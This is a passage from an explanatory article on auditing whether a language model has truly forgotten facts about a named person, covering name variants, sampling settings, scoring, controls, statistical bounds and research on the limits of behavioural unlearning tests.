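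Nicknames and romanizations are usually few enough to test in full. For misspellings, the test needs a sample of the common ones, to show what users are likely to run into, and a random sample from the mechanical list, to estimate results for the rest of that list. If the developer added variants to the forget set, the test also needs forms that were not in it, such as "Yekaterina Zhuravlova", since it would otherwise show only that the model learned its training examples.

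### Asking the questions

Both models should get identical questions and settings, with a new conversation for each question. The settings matter because most published tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, while chat services usually sample, so less likely answers sometimes appear. If the model gives a fact in 1% of its sampled answers, a greedy test will probably miss it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^128).

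Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested whether unlearned information reappears under repeated sampling, drawing 200 answers to each question. In one TOFU example, the question gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for his name, Moshe Ben-David. After unlearning with NPO, the most revealing of 128 answers named someone else, Amos Golan, when the model could choose only from the few most likely tokens, but one of 128 gave the right name when it could choose from all tokens.

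The number of tokens the model could choose from mattered more than temperature, the setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. An auditor of a chat service can use the service's own settings. If a model's weights are published, the auditor should also sample from all tokens, because users choose the settings.

### Scoring the answers

A simple rule is enough to grade answers about short facts. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* ignores capitalization, extra spaces, surrounding quotation marks and final punctuation, then counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Kazan", this rule would wrongly accept "She was not born in Kazan" and wrongly reject the city's name written in Cyrillic.

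Word overlap with the reference is a worse measure when the reference is a full sentence. "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova was born in Moscow" shares five of its six words with "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova was born in Kazan" but gets the only important one wrong. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested ROUGE, a word-overlap score, on 30 models trained on a set of facts and 30 that were not. ROUGE separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.79, while the best of the twelve measures compared reached 0.95.

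Another language model can judge longer answers, but its judgments need checking. Wei and colleagues used a judge to rate how well a fact could be inferred from related ones, and compared its ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 cases. The ratings agreed closely, though the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps. For a name test, the auditor might check a sample of judgments by hand for each form of the name, because a judge that works well on English names may do worse on Cyrillic ones. Recording refusals, wrong answers and gibberish separately also helps, since all three count the same toward the reduction.

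### Controls

The first control is the guessing rate, which the auditor measures with several made-up names similar to the real one, such as Yevdokia Zhimrelova, in the same set of forms. The original model and the changed one both need this control because a removal can alter the way a model guesses. A model that has learned to refuse questions about Zhuravlyova may start refusing questions about any unfamiliar name, and its guessing rate will then fall to zero. The guessing rates allow a correction:

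*corrected reduction = 1 − (correct after − guesses after) ÷ (correct before − guesses before)*

The second control is a namesake. If the model correctly answered 16 of 20 questions about the athlete Ekaterina Zhuravleva before the removal and 9 afterwards, the removal has probably damaged what it knew about her. If the model has forgotten just as much about someone with an unrelated name, the damage is general and has little to do with the shared name.

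The best control is a model that never trained on the person. Nobody is likely to have one for someone who appears in web data. If a company fine-tuned a public model on its own customer records, it can use the original public model as the control, as long as the customer wasn't already in that model's training data.

Reisizadeh and colleagues had such a model for the TOFU authors, and it changes how their results read. They used a second program to decide whether an answer contained the fact, and estimated the chance that at least one of several answers did:

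| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Never trained on the authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The model that had never seen the authors scored 0.622 (last row), presumably because some answers are easy to guess and the scoring program makes errors, so BLUR-NPO's score of more than one half doesn't show that it leaks more than half of the facts. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the original model and the one that never saw the authors remains after removal. For NPO, this is 31% with one answer and 47% with 128, so repeated sampling uncovered more surviving knowledge, though much less than the raw score of 0.745 would imply.

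Twenty facts under five forms of the name, with three wordings of each question, make 300 questions about one person. Asking them about Zhuravlyova and four controls (three made-up people and one namesake), before and after the removal, takes 3,000 answers, even without repeated sampling.

### Reading the results

In a new invented example, a developer trains the removal on the canonical name alone. An auditor then tests 20 facts, each of which the original model knew under at least one form:

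| Surface form | Correct before | Correct after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yekaterina Zhuravlyova | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| yekaterina zhuravlyova | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| Yekatarina Zhuravlyova | 13 | 5 | 62% |
| Katya Zhuravlyova | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Екатерина Журавлёва | 9 | 8 | 11% |
| All forms pooled | 63 | 19 | 70% |

The removal worked almost completely for two forms of the name, partly for the misspelling, and hardly at all for the nickname and the Cyrillic name. The pooled reduction suggests that it mostly worked because the average weights each form by its baseline recall. The canonical name and its lowercase copy account for 35 of the 63 correct answers before removal, so the forms closest to the training data dominate the pooled figure.

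The pooled reduction also depends on which forms the auditor includes, even when the model is the same. If, with the name in capital letters, the model answered 17 questions correctly before removal and none afterwards, adding that form would raise the reduction to 76%. Leaving out the lowercase form instead would lower it to 61%.

Correcting for guessing doesn't change this picture. If the model gets 2 of 20 right by chance both before and after unlearning, the corrected reduction is 73% for the misspelling, 25% for the nickname and 14% for the Cyrillic name. Guessing does affect how sure the auditor can be that anything survived. A model with a 10% chance of guessing each answer gets 8 or more out of 20 right less than once in 2,000 tests, so the Cyrillic result is almost certainly real recall. It gets 5 or more right about 4% of the time, so the "Katya" result could still be luck. More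 questions under that form would settle whether it is.

Zhuravlyova wants the model to stop giving out facts about her, and a user needs only one form of her name that still works to get them. Many Russian speakers would type the Cyrillic form first. A fact therefore counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't recall it under any form, just as Peleg and colleagues count a fact in SUITE as forgotten only if no question reveals it.

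The table doesn't show how many facts fail this rule. If the facts recalled under the other forms are all among the eight recalled in Cyrillic, eight survive. If no fact is recalled under more than one form, 1 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 19 survive. To find the actual number, the auditor has to record the result for each fact under each form. If 11 survive, the removal has erased or hidden 9 of the 20 facts, or 45%, although the pooled reduction is 70% and the reduction under the canonical name alone is 100%.

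As in SUITE, every extra attempt makes the strict rule harder to pass. With a 10% guessing rate and five independent attempts, about 8 of the 20 facts would seem to survive a perfect removal (20 × (1 − 0.9^5)). The true number is probably lower, because a model tends to give the same default answer each time, which makes its guesses less independent. The auditor can measure this number by applying the same rule to the made-up names.

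### How much a clean result rules out

Under the canonical name, the model recalled nothing in 20 questions. That doesn't prove that it would recall nothing in the next 20. If it still answered a share *p* of such questions correctly, the chance of missing all of *n* independent questions would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n*

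If the model answers none of 60 questions about the person correctly, its true recall rate could still be as high as about 5%. With 300 questions the upper limit is about 1%, and with the 20 in the table it is 14%. One correct answer in 20, as under the lowercase name, raises the limit to about 22%, so the test can't establish that recall differs between the lowercase name and a form with no correct answers.

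Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a general version of this limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also works when some answers leak. They apply it to repeated answers to one question to bound the chance that the next answer reveals the fact. Unlike answers to different questions about one person, these answers are independent, because the model samples each one afresh.

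If the model has lost Zhuravlyova's birthplace, it will probably fail every question about it, however the auditor words the question. Fifteen failures on the birthplace, from three wordings under each of five forms, therefore provide much less evidence than fifteen failures on fifteen facts. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much the repetition is worth:

*effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

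Here, *m* is the number of questions about each fact, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for questions that always succeed or fail together. For the 300 questions, *m* is 15. If ρ is 0, a clean result gives a limit of 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 questions are equivalent to about 38 independent questions, and the limit is about 8%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 20, and the limit is back at 14%.

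Results for the same form of the name may be correlated even when the questions ask about different facts. A form that escapes a localized edit for one fact is likely to escape the edits for others, and a misspelling that the model doesn't recognize will fail on every fact. To estimate how many misspellings still work, the auditor should therefore count misspellings, not questions. If none of 60 misspellings drawn at random gets any fact out of the model, up to 5% of the whole list might still work. For the roughly 325,000 forms with one error in each word, that is about 16,000. Most are spellings nobody would type, which is a reason to test the common ones separately.

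### What answers cannot show

An audit's result describes only what the model answered, however many questions the auditor asks. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, a position paper from October, distinguish behavioural forgetting from information inaccessibility. Behavioural forgetting means that a model appears to have forgotten the information when asked a particular set of questions. Information is inaccessible when nobody can recover it by any of a specified range of methods. Tests can establish behavioural forgetting, but they can only add evidence of inaccessibility.

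The paper proposes three levels of testing. The basic level uses the original questions. The next reaches the same information by a different route without changing the meaning, for example by translating the question or writing it in another script. Tests of name variants belong at this level. The hardest level covers deliberate attempts to recover the information, including further training. Lizzo and Heck recommend reporting which routes a test covered. In Zhuravlyova's case, that would mean listing the name forms, languages, number of facts and sampling settings beside every figure.

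The core of their argument is sound, since a single route that still works is enough to show that testing the original questions wasn't enough. But their evidence comes from Lizzo and Heck's January study of cross-lingual unlearning, as the October paper acknowledges, and the scores by language for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 are the same in both. The January study has two conflicting scores for Mixtral, 0.215 and 0.334, and the October paper uses only 0.215. The two papers should therefore count as one study in the evidence on names in other scripts.

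The central example also doesn't show that Llama 3 still gives the right answers in Hindi. After a removal in English, the model passed TOFU's statistical test in English (0.257) and failed it for Hindi in Devanagari (0.0396, where passing requires more than 0.1), but a model can fail the test without giving the right answers. The score before the removal was practically zero, so the removal had changed a good deal. The study also uses only one method and invented authors. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge both limits and add that real personal information learned during pretraining may behave differently.

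Wei and colleagues found another way in which testing with direct questions overstates forgetting. They had a judge rate, from 0 to 5, how confidently someone could infer a fact from what the model still accepted as true. When the judge saw related facts as well as the target fact, rather than the target fact alone, the measured effectiveness of removal fell by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them.

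In one case, a model's answers became uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, so the judge could infer the connection. Facts about a person can be linked in the same way. A model that no longer gives Zhuravlyova's birthplace may still name her school and the city it is in.

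The same study shows that a count of right and wrong answers leaves out how confident the model is. If the probability of "Yes" to "Was Katya Zhuravlyova born in Kazan?" falls from 97% to 55%, the model still recalls the fact, but at 45% the fact may count as forgotten, although the two results hardly differ. Wei and colleagues found that including less confident facts made it easier to infer the target. An auditor who can see the probabilities should therefore report them for each form of the name. They should also ask about false birthplaces, because a model that says "Yes" to every city doesn't know the answer.

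A clean result for every form of the name doesn't cover questions that describe the person without naming them, and Maharjan and Liu found that models could still connect facts about a person who was only described. The result also applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. *OpenUnlearning* cites work in which a model that had passed a privacy test failed it after quantization, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A developer who plans to compress the model should retest the compressed version.

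Inspecting the model's internal state gives evidence that answers can't. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compare three models: the original, the unlearned one and one that never saw the forget set. They copy the hidden states of the never-trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. Then they do the same with the unlearned model. If its states cause an equally large drop, the fact is gone from that layer. If they cause no drop, the original model can still read the fact from them. The score for a fact is:

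*score = sum of (drop from never-trained model × share of that drop from unlearned model) ÷ sum of drops from never-trained model*

The score is a weighted average over the layers that encode the fact. Each layer's share is the unlearned model's drop divided by the never-trained model's drop, capped at 1, and its weight is the never-trained model's drop. Suppose two layers encode the fact. In the first, the drop is 4 for the never-trained model and 1 for the unlearned model, so the share is 0.25. In the second, both drops are 1, so the share is 1. The score is (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4, where 0 means the fact is intact and 1 means it is erased.

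Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures on small Llama models with TOFU's invented authors. Their score separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.722 for ROUGE. They also found that the depth of removal varied between types of prompt after the same unlearning method, which is a reason to calculate the score separately for each form of a name. The score requires a model that never trained on the person, so the company with its own customer records can calculate it, but an auditor checking a large public model for Zhuravlyova cannot.
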